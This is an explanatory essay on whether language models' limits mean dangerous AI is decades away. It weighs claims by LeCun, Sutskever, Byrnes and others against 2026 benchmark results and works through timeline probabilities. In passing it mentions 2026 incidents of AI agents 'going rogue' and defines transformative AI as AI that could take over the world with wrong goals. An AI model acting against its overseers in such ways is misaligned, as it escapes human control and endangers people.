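# Whether the limits of language models mean that dangerous AI is decades away

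## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the leading AI companies hope to turn them into machines that match people at most kinds of thinking. Many critics expect that effort to fall short. Some of them argue that if language models cannot become generally intelligent, then AI able to cause a catastrophe is decades away. Scott Alexander (2026) states the argument in its simplest form in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* before attacking it. The argument is that language models can never be AGI (artificial general intelligence), that AGI needs a "new paradigm", meaning a different basic method of building AI, and that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. Proponents of longer written versions, which circulated in 2025, accept that something beyond language models will come eventually. They hold that nobody knows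 what it is or how long the search will take, and that even a method discovered tomorrow would be very unlikely to grow into a working AGI within seven years.

Yann LeCun is probably the most prominent scientist who holds the premise. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on deep learning, and he left Meta to build an alternative to language models at his own well-funded company, AMI Labs. He told a Paris conference in July 2026 that language models are useful but will not get to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports from an October interview that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, though in the article itself the "zero concerns" are about that year's incidents of AI agents going rogue,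 which he considers preventable. In May, he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*.

LeCun relies on the bare inference less than those statements together suggest. At a public session in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the moderator asked whether his optimism came from believing that language models will never become all-powerful. LeCun agreed that it did, but added that he had no doubt machines would one day match or surpass people in nearly all domains, possibly within a decade, though probably later. His optimism therefore cannot rest only on such machines being far off.

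The rest of LeCun's confidence comes from engineering. He wants systems that pursue an explicit objective and can only do so within fixed guardrails, which would make them "safe by construction". He contrasts them with language models, whose objective comes from the user's prompt and is only weakly specified. A talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?* includes the same idea, that safety should come from the design and not from fine-tuning afterwards. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he added that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and gave the orangutan as an example of a clever animal without that wish. He conceded to Digital Watch's audience that how to choose the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". The plan has no bearing on when human-level AI will arrive. LeCun could be relaxed about it arriving in five years if the plan works, and the limits of language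 models would not make up for the plan's failure.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these strengths when the network makes mistakes. When the network has many layers, this method is called deep learning. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the parts of its input that are relevant to the task, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

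In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict text. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training software then adjusts the network's weights so that the word that did come next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about facts, styles and how ideas connect, because all of those help it predict the next word. LeCun points out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that the method suits text because the list of possible words is finite. He had spent years trying to make it work on video, with much less success.

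After pretraining, developers train the model with rewards. The model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A person can choose the reply they prefer, while automatic checks can score mathematics and code, for example by running a program's tests. Pretraining teaches the model to predict what a human writer put next, but here it can be rewarded for any solution that succeeds, including one that nobody has ever written down. Developers have used this training to get models to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They then build software around the trained model that lets it search the web, run programs and pursue a goal over many actions.

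People still use "language model" to mean the whole system of the network that predicts text, the further training with rewards, the image and other inputs, and the software for using tools. An objection to pure next-word prediction therefore does not necessarily apply to language models in this broader sense, which is the one that matters for a forecast.

Scaling means improving a model by giving the same basic method more computing power, data and parameters. Researchers have invested heavily in it because performance has tended to rise with these inputs in a regular way, a pattern known as a scaling law. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000. The same report says that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from the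 later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, and less from size. Someone who says that scaling has run out may therefore mean only that bigger pretraining runs now bring little improvement. A plateau in the stronger sense is a point after which scaling any of these things, including later training and computation during use, adds little ability. Experts disagree about whether one is near.

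### General intelligence, danger and timelines

In this report, AGI, or general intelligence, means AI that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, including long projects without human help. Other sources define it differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent with test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, arguing that human cognition is not general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. LeCun dislikes the term for the same reason, and says in *Learning Abstractions* that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat them at chess.

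Using the same definition of AGI throughout an argument is more important than which definition is used. If a sceptic requires an AGI to learn a new skill from as few examples as a person needs, it is easier to argue that language models will never qualify, but harder to argue that nothing short of AGI could be dangerous. A system might need a thousand times more examples than a child and still learn to break into computers. An argument that uses the demanding definition in one place and a looser one in another will seem stronger than it is.

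Dangerous AI means AI able to cause or enable a catastrophe. Someone might misuse a system, to make a biological weapon for example; a system might fail by accident in a setting where failure is disastrous; or people might lose control of a system that acts against their interests. These dangers require different abilities, so the claim that AI is not dangerous yet is incomplete unless it specifies the danger. LeCun's greatest worry, at least for the short term, is that a handful of companies could end up supplying everyone's information through their AI assistants, as he told the 2025 session in *Steering the future of AI*. That would harm culture and democracy, and it would not require superhuman AI.

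A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some kind of AI arrives. People often quote a single year, usually the median, by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Two forecasters who both name 2050 may still give very different chances of arrival by 2032, such as 2 percent and 20 percent. "Decades away" is also ambiguous. It can mean that arrival is most likely more than twenty years away, or that earlier arrival is so improbable that nobody needs to plan for it. Only the second claim, which is far stronger, would justify much relaxation.

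### The steps

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Language models will not reach general intelligence.
2. No other method will reach it soon.
3. Only general intelligence is dangerous.

Therefore dangerous AI is decades away.

If "soon" means "within the next few decades" and AGI keeps one meaning throughout, the conclusion follows from the three premises. But public debate is mostly about step 1, which is a claim about what one method can do. That claim would be just as true if a better method appeared next spring, so the conclusion's timescale has to come from step 2.

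Knowing the limits of one technology does not tell us whether or how soon another will get past them, as the history of aviation shows. In 1940 an engineer could have said, correctly, that propellers would not take an aircraft past the speed of sound in level flight. A rocket plane did it in 1947. But the speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as a historical analogue for a future in which AI progress stalls.

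Steps 2 and 3 often go unstated, perhaps because they seem to be part of step 1. To someone who believes that language models are the only serious attempt at AGI, "language models will fail" and "AGI is far off" can sound like the same claim. Proponents who write longer cases at least say that a successor, a paradigm able to do what language models cannot, would take a long time to mature. Some also state step 3, that only a system with human-level adaptability, reliability and efficiency in learning could take over the world. That may be true, but it doesn't address the possibility that a person uses a less capable system to do something terrible.

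LeCun holds step 1 firmly. On step 2 he is at most a mild sceptic, because he is trying to build the other method himself. On step 3, he told TIME in 2023 that existing systems posed no existential risk, and he compared stories of AI-designed pathogens to the schemes of a James Bond villain. Yet in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". His remedy is a world model, a system that predicts how its actions will change a situation. He may not have been referring to catastrophe, but his remark suggests that a system could be unsafe because it lacks an ability that general intelligence would include.

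### The two waits

Step 2 is easier to argue about once it is split into parts. For a successor to become dangerous, somebody has to find the new method, and then developers have to make it powerful:

> time to a dangerous successor = wait for the new idea + development time

The wait runs from today to the first working demonstration of the new method, and development time runs from that demonstration to a system powerful enough to matter for safety. The dividing line is a demonstration rather than a paper because ideas often sit in papers for years before anyone gets them to do something useful. A successor may already exist on paper, in which case part of the wait is over without anyone knowing. LeCun speaks in *Learning Abstractions* of needing "a few conceptual breakthroughs". If researchers must make them one after another, the wait is the total time they all take. If different groups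 can work on them at the same time, the wait is the time the slowest one takes, plus the time needed to combine the results.

The two terms can differ greatly. In the same conversation, LeCun says that a research idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and gives deep learning as an example. But once the first papers had shown that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every speech system on mobile phones was using a neural network within eighteen months. This shows that rapid adoption can follow a long search, but eighteen months is not an estimate for AI's next paradigm, because adopting a better speech recogniser is a much smaller job than developing a general intelligence.

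A sceptic who says dangerous AI is decades away has to defend a long wait for the new idea, a long time to develop it, or moderate estimates for both that add up to decades. Saying that nobody knows what the new idea is is not quite enough, because uncertainty about when something will happen is a reason to spread probability over many dates, including early ones.

Some invented numbers show what spreading does. Suppose a forecaster thinks the wait is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 20 years, thinks the same of development time, and sees no connection between the two. There are nine equally likely totals, in years:

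| | Development: 2 | Development: 5 | Development: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait: 2** | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| **Wait: 5** | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| **Wait: 20** | 22 | 25 | 40 |

The median of each term is 5 years, but the median of the total is 22, because a long delay in any one term makes the total long. This forecaster can honestly say that a dangerous successor is probably more than two decades away. But four of the nine totals are ten years or less, so the same forecaster also sees a 44 percent chance of one within ten years. A listener who heard only the first statement would badly underestimate that chance.

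Step 3 is separate from the sum of the wait and the development time, which together measure how long a successor takes. Even if both were very long, language models, or something built on them, could become dangerous well short of general intelligence. A plateau would stop language models from improving, but it would not remove existing models or keep people from finding new uses for them.

### The opposite error

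Even though step 1 does not establish the conclusion, it could still matter whether language models fail. Alexander comes close to denying this at the end of his essay. He argues that the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from the scaling of language models, and that this may work even if they stall, because a new paradigm might arrive too soon to cause much delay and would probably pick up where language models stopped, at the same rate. This argument makes a substantial claim about each of the two terms. It assumes that the wait for a new paradigm will be short, and that most of what companies have built for language models will carry over to a method nobody has yet identified. Both assumptions could be right, but they need evidence of their own, just as the sceptic's long delays do.

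Learning that language models cannot lead to dangerous AI should push back the forecast of anyone who gave them a real chance of getting there first. If dangerous AI could come from either language models or a successor, it arrives on whichever date is earlier. Ruling out language models changes nothing in futures where the successor would have come first anyway, but in all the others dangerous AI arrives later or never. Someone who expected it by 2030 because of the progress of language models would therefore need a new reason to keep that date. However, the failure of language models might speed up the search for a successor. Alexander thinks that the big companies will not risk new paradigms while scaling still works, and that they would try the available alternatives within months if it stopped working. That would bring the successor forward and recover some of the lost time, though there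 is no general reason to expect it to recover all of it.

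## What it means to say language models will not reach general intelligence

In February 2025 Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 he said at Davos that language models will never achieve humanlike intelligence and that AI needs a completely different approach, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. The second claim is stronger, because it also rules out language models that developers improve in ways other than making them bigger. Either claim could be taken as step 1 of the argument.

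People who assert step 1 may mean any of four things, which get stronger down the list:

1. The pretraining claim: more pretraining alone will not produce AGI.
2. The language-model claim: language models will not produce it even with reward training, tools and memory.
3. The transformer claim: no AI built on the transformer design will produce it, however developers train it.
4. The deep-learning claim: no system made only of neural networks will produce it.

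### Who holds which claim

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, makes the case for the pretraining claim. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he pointed out that the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. But he also noted that companies had already moved on to scaling reward training, and might be using more computing power for it than for pretraining. So the pretraining claim leaves little for a successor to add, because developers have been supplementing pretraining with other methods for years.

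Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects the first AGI to learn the way a brain does, writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that no extra data, reward training or surrounding software will take language models to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He calls this a belief that he won't argue for there, and adds that he could be wrong. He does argue that a better learning algorithm exists, because the human cortex runs one. The cortex starts out more or less uniform, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah. This is a good reason to think a successor to language models is possible, but it doesn't show that language models can't reach the same abilities by a clumsier method.

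Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes a milder version of the claim. He told audiences at Davos that AGI would not come from models built exactly like today's, and that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". According to Kahn, the gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Such a successor could still be a language model with two new parts, whereas LeCun wants to replace the language model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the claim, and said at the same meeting that models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

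Hardly anyone argues that the transformer design itself rules out general intelligence. A commenter on another of Byrnes's posts, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, thought that his reasoning, if it works, counts against all transformers, not only models that imitate text. LeCun's argument doesn't depend on this claim, since he objects to what networks learn to predict and from what data. If the claim were true, a successor would need a new network design, but the change might be modest. The same commenter wondered about one such change, feeding the activations of a transformer's last layer back into its first layer at the next step.

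Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, comes closest to the deep-learning claim. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach that represents knowledge as explicit rules and logical relations. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* illustrates the appeal of this combination with an experiment by the researcher Jiayuan Mao, in which a system answered questions about the objects in a scene, such as whether the rubber one was behind the green one. A pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. When a symbolic program handled the relations between objects, a tenth of the examples was enough, and a hundredth still gave 92 percent.

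Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, thinks that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". His 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" argues that since the 1950s, methods relying on data and computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human insight. LeCun also rejects the symbolic route, and Sutskever told Patel that there is "nothing deep learning can't do". The dispute is harder to define now that language models write and run their own programs, which are symbolic tools. If such a system counts as a language model, Marcus's remedy is already partly in place.

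### What the AAAI survey asked

People usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, as evidence that experts doubt this route to AGI. In AAAI (2025), the survey's report, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That phrase is broader and vaguer than "language models", though people often retell the result as a finding about them. A respondent who took "scaling up" to mean bigger pretraining runs was endorsing the pretraining claim, while one who took "current AI approaches" to cover all of machine learning was saying something close to the deep-learning claim.

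The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the response rate for the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

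Their doubts extended beyond pretraining. When AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 62 percent of those who answered said at least half. Scientific American reports that the "vast majority" of members did not think neural networks alone could match human intelligence. So in early 2025 many academics held something like the strongest claim on the list. AAAI published these answers a year before the most relevant test of them, ARC-AGI-3, existed.

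### The ceiling on imitation

Byrnes points out that pretraining teaches a network to imitate what people wrote, but that those people were learning while they wrote. A mathematician who spends a month on an unfamiliar problem writes her last page of notes with a brain that the work has changed. A trained network has fixed weights, so to imitate her whole month, it would have to reproduce the effects of those lasting changes in its temporary activity. Byrnes thinks that no realistic network can do this, so a model can copy what learners have produced without acquiring their ability to learn.

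To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines removing all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data and training a language model on the rest. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks as part of its input and asked hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because the concepts in linear algebra build on one another. For example, nobody can understand eigenvectors without already understanding something about matrices and how to multiply them.

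The technical part of the argument is that the number of layers in a transformer limits how long a chain of new concepts it can work out, if each concept has to build on the one before. A transformer produces each word by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass information only moves up the stack. For example, if a topic needs a chain of thirty new concepts and one pass can build ten (both numbers are invented), the model never reaches the thirtieth.

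One reply is that a model can write notes. It can work out ten concepts, write down an explanation, and read it on the next pass, starting from the eleventh. Models that reason at length before answering already get around the limit on depth in roughly this way. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more text to read, like extra pages in a textbook. The weights haven't changed, so the model has to decode all ten concepts again before it can go on. He says a human student is different because after a few weeks she has come to understand the sentences in the book.

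The commenter who raised this reply then argued more carefully that a model stores some of its internal activity from reading earlier text and can use it in later passes, which partly substitutes for changing its weights. He added that reward training could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one doesn't help. He conceded that current models are bad at this and would fail the linear algebra test. The disagreement depends on whether a short piece of text can ever convey enough understanding to a model whose weights don't change.

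Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment. His evidence is indirect: companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models struggle more in peculiar private codebases than on common tasks. This evidence fits his theory, but it would also fit a more ordinary one, in which models are worse at tasks they have had less training on, and more varied training would help.

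### The price of learning from rewards

Reward training offers a way past imitation. The trouble is how little a model learns from each attempt, which Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts into numbers. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, the technical name for training by reward.) If a task can only be passed or failed, and the model passes with probability *p*, the result of one attempt carries on average

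> −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits

of information. This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals one bit. At a success rate of 10 percent it is about 0.47. A hard task might take a million words or more of reasoning and action, so the model gets at most one bit per million words generated, whereas in pretraining every word of the text gives it something to learn from. For the same amount of computation, the report estimates, reward training yields something like a millionth as much information. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, and AGI by most definitions requires very long ones.

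Sutskever told Patel about a partial remedy, the value function, which is a learned estimate of how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. A model with a good value function could likewise learn from a failed approach as soon as it gave up on it. Sutskever thinks a value function would make reward training faster, but that anything done with one could also be done without it.

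The calculation also counts every bit as equally useful, which is doubtful. One bit about whether a program works may improve a model's programming more than thousands of bits about how people end their sentences. The estimate gives a reason to expect progress through reward training to become expensive, but it doesn't identify any task that such training can never teach.

### Learning from few examples

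Sutskever thinks the most basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for a hundred hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more.

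His evidence comes partly from everyday experience with models. When fixing a bug, a model would introduce a second one, apologise, and then bring back the first while fixing the second. He also suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, design practice tasks that resemble the public tests. If models generalise poorly, that would explain why they score so well on tests but disappoint in practical work. Teenagers, by contrast, learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each action.

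One reply is that evolution had already prepared the teenager to learn to drive. Human vision and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and pretraining may be the machine's slow substitute for that. Sutskever accepts this for driving, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. People learn those quickly too, so he concludes that they have a better general method of learning than models do. He has ideas about what that method is but declined to discuss them. He also said that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which is a possible obstacle.

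The objection that language models need far more practice than people to learn the same thing seems the hardest to answer, because anyone can check the comparison. Its weakness is that it concerns efficiency. A company that can afford a million practice problems may not care that a student needs only fifty, at least in fields where problems are cheap to produce. The inefficiency matters much more where experience is scarce or slow to gain, as in running a laboratory or a business.

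### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of explaining something to a language model, which won't remember it in the next conversation unless developers have added a way to store it. The model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Sutskever thinks continual learning is so important that "AGI" is a misleading target. People lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning, so he imagines superintelligence as something like a very eager fifteen-year-old who could be sent off to become a doctor or a programmer.

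Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, sees evidence for the gap in how slowly AI has spread through companies. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he says that the models lack abilities that most jobs need, and he dismisses as "cope" the common defense that any new technology takes time to spread. That was a fair reading of 2025, but slow adoption has many causes, such as liability, habit and old software, so it is weak evidence that the models lack any particular ability.

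Developers can try to supply the ability by leaving the weights alone and giving the model better notes and longer memory, or by changing the weights while the model is in use. The first approach leads back to the argument about linear algebra. With the second, retraining a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and retraining from scratch costs too much to do often. One commenter under Byrnes's post pointed to work from February 2026 by the company Sakana AI, which trained a second network to turn a document immediately into a small adjustment to a language model's weights. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't think it amounted to "real" continual learning.

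He also said that if engineers built a loop that gathered a model's experience and kept retraining the model on it, and the loop worked, he would credit the loop for the learning and not the imitation. That is reasonable as a statement about imitation. But it means the claim that language models will not reach general intelligence could remain technically true after such a success, with sceptics calling the result a successor and companies selling it as the next version of the same product. For anyone worried about danger, it matters more when the system works than what people call it.

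### Predicting the consequences of actions

LeCun's main objection is that language models have no world model, so they can't plan as he thinks people do, by comparing what different actions would lead to. He said at Davos that he "cannot imagine that we can build agentic systems" without that ability. He also thinks text is a poor source for a world model. According to Dina, he told the Paris conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. AMI Labs therefore trains on video, and its systems are meant to predict at the level of objects and concepts rather than predict every pixel, as some other video models do.

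According to AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, an agent that only watches text or video "cannot learn how to make decisions and act for itself". To learn this, it has to interact with the world and see what happens. That requirement would be a problem for LeCun as well. The chapter also finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied agents that match people.

One answer to LeCun is that predicting text well may force a network to build some model of what the text describes. Another is that reward training already lets language models act and observe the results, though in software rather than the physical world. Until 2026 it was hard to tell how much either answer weakened his argument. LeCun said in April that almost none of the systems people call agents could predict the outcomes of their actions, and that they were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according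 to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### The results of 2026

The benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is well suited to testing these objections. It is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based worlds that look like simple video games and come without instructions. A player has to learn the controls and the goal by trying actions, build an internal model of how the world behaves, and plan. The games involve no language or outside knowledge, so a model can't rely on what it has read. People could solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

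By November, AI could solve the games that ARC Prize (2026) had described in the middle of the year as easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on how ARC Prize runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent on a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has defended using such settings as long as they are available to all customers and were not developed for this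 test.

Both sides of the argument about continual learning can cite that gap as evidence. With only notes, the model lost more than a third of its score, which is roughly what Byrnes would expect. But a better memory closed the gap, and the setups differ only in what the model can carry forward. The games don't settle the argument, because each involves far fewer concepts that build on one another than linear algebra does.

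GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It built compact models of the rules of unfamiliar games, written in a shorthand it made up. This is the best evidence so far against LeCun's claim that language models can't have a world model, since the model had to work out the consequences of its actions in places it had never seen. LeCun could reasonably answer that a turn-based game with crisp rules is nothing like a cluttered room. Sutskever's objection also still partly holds, because the action count leaves out all the training that came before the game. Developers had months to build similar practice games, and cheaper models that do well on the previous version of the test still fail this one. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for instance, scored 78 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 6 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

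Three other results from the autumn cover mathematics, freelance work and robot control. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best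 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Some older sceptical predictions fit these numbers poorly. Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in 2022, gave examples of mistakes, such as a system that took an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough. The mistakes were real, but deep learning did not stall then. *A Bear Case*, a widely read forum post from 2025, predicted that reward training would make language models reliable in some fixed settings and that they would fail outside them. Games that a model has never seen are among the clearest tests of that prediction, even allowing for practice on similar ones. LeCun's "completely helpless" proved too strong within eight months, at least for simulated robots.

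### What sceptics still point to

The skeptics' strongest evidence still comes from the physical world. At Davos, LeCun said that language models could already pass the bar exam, but there were no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, under all conditions. A simulated humanoid that fails 39 times in 100 is far from reliable enough for people to trust it near a stove. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that language models have absorbed every book about driving and still can't drive a car. Waymo's robotaxis can, but they run on other kinds of AI that learn from real and virtual driving. Neither kind of system learns to drive in ten hours, as a teenager does.

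Critics also complain that language models are uneven. People have strengths and weaknesses too, but *A Bear Case* argues that models differ in kind, because they can excel at one task and fail at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do the second. The Remote Labor Index is compatible with this. AI still does worse than a professional on well over half of its freelance projects, and these have a clear brief and a clear end, as do the tasks Byrnes expects models to be best at. His own test is much harder, requiring an AI to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

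Another proposed limit is originality. Hassabis said in January that an AI on a par with people would have to not only solve hard problems but also come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which is "much harder". AI systems have since proved some very famous conjectures, but it was people who had posed them. Byrnes similarly says that models have yet to produce useful new conceptual frameworks. This would be a serious limit if it lasted, but very few people produce such frameworks either, so most people would not meet a definition of AGI that required them.

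On this evidence, the pretraining claim is probably right, and hardly any developer acts as if it were wrong. The transformer and deep-learning claims need an argument that something is impossible in principle. Byrnes's point about depth is the most serious attempt, but it depends on an experiment that he says nobody has run. The language-model claim, which is what most people mean by step 1, is still disputed. Its defenders can name real gaps, above all in lasting learning and in the physical world, but their case weakened considerably in 2026, and anyone who was confident of it in 2025 should be less confident now. The claim could still be true, so suppose for the sake of argument that no amount of reward training, tools or memory will turn a language model into a general intelligence.

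## How far the claim should move a forecast

Anyone who comes to accept that language models will not reach AGI should change their forecast. How much depends on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. For now, this section keeps the assumption in step 3 of the argument that only AGI is dangerous, so the danger arrives when AGI does.

Let *L* be the statement that language models suffice for AGI, and *D* the statement that AGI arrives within ten years. There are two ways for *D* to come true. Either language models suffice and get there in time, or they don't and a successor gets there in time. The law of total probability adds the two up:

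> P(*D*) = P(*L*) × P(*D* | *L*) + P(not *L*) × P(*D* | not *L*)

The vertical bar means "given". The overall chance of AGI within ten years is the average of the chance if language models suffice and the chance if they don't, each weighted by how likely that case is.

For illustration, take a forecaster who thinks it is a coin toss whether language models suffice. If they do, she gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years, since even a method that works can take longer than its developers hope. If they don't, she gives a successor a 20 percent chance of arriving in that time. All three numbers are invented. Her total is

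> 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

or 50 percent. Now she learns for certain that language models don't suffice. The first term disappears, the second no longer needs to be multiplied by a half, and her forecast drops to 20 percent. This is a big change. A government that had been planning around an even chance could reasonably put some of those plans off. But she still sees one chance in five of AGI within ten years.

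Her starting opinion of language models determines how far she falls but not where she lands:

| Chance that language models suffice | AGI within ten years, before the news | AGI within ten years, after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 26% | 20% |

Learning that *L* is false should change the forecast of an enthusiast for language models a lot, and that of someone who already doubted them very little. If the two agree about successors to language models, they end up with the same forecast. The argument therefore depends most on P(*D* | not *L*), which is step 2 expressed as a probability. A person who concludes that AGI is not coming in the next ten years has set that probability close to zero.

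In practice, nobody learns for certain whether step 1 is true. With these numbers, if the forecaster's confidence in language models falls by ten points, her forecast should fall by six, because 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06. A disappointing year for the big companies might move her from 50 to 40 percent on language models, and so from 50 to 44 percent on AGI. Good results should raise her forecast by the same rule.

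The rule also shows how sure a sceptic has to be. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* asks readers to allow at least a 1 percent chance of very advanced AI within five years. One reply argues that even this is too high, because the chance in any given decade starts out at "way less than 1%" and the progress of language models, which lack things that AGI needs, is not good evidence for raising it. Suppose a more generous sceptic thinks that if language models fail, their successors have a 1 percent chance of leading to AGI within ten years, but admits a 10 percent chance of being wrong about language models. If language models would in that case have an 80 percent chance of leading to AGI within ten years, the total is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 9 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of being wrong. To get the total below 2 percent, the sceptic would have to be almost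 99 percent sure that language models will fail. That much confidence was hard to defend in 2025, and it is harder to defend after the results of 2026.

The starting point in that reply is also too low. A chance well under 1 percent per decade may be right for a decade picked at random from human history, but in almost all of those decades nobody was trying to build a thinking machine or had the computers to do it.

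### One chance in five per decade

Suppose the forecaster is left with her 20 percent, and suppose that the chance of a successor arriving is the same every year. The yearly chance is then about 2.2 percent, and the probability that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is 0.8 raised to the power *t*/10. The median wait is the *t* at which this equals one half:

> *t* = 10 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.8) ≈ 31 years

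She would therefore be right to say that AGI is probably decades away, since there is a 64 percent chance that it takes more than twenty years and a 33 percent chance that it takes more than fifty. She would also be right to say that there is a serious chance of it within ten years. Both statements describe the same probability curve, even though they sound like the positions of opposing camps.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that people who worry about AI tend to stress that the world could be transformed within a few years, while more conservative people stress that it will more likely take ten or twenty. He says both are true on his own distribution. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, but his 80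 percent interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks a single year is a bad summary of such a wide distribution, partly because most people would consider the forecast wrong if nothing had happened by that year.

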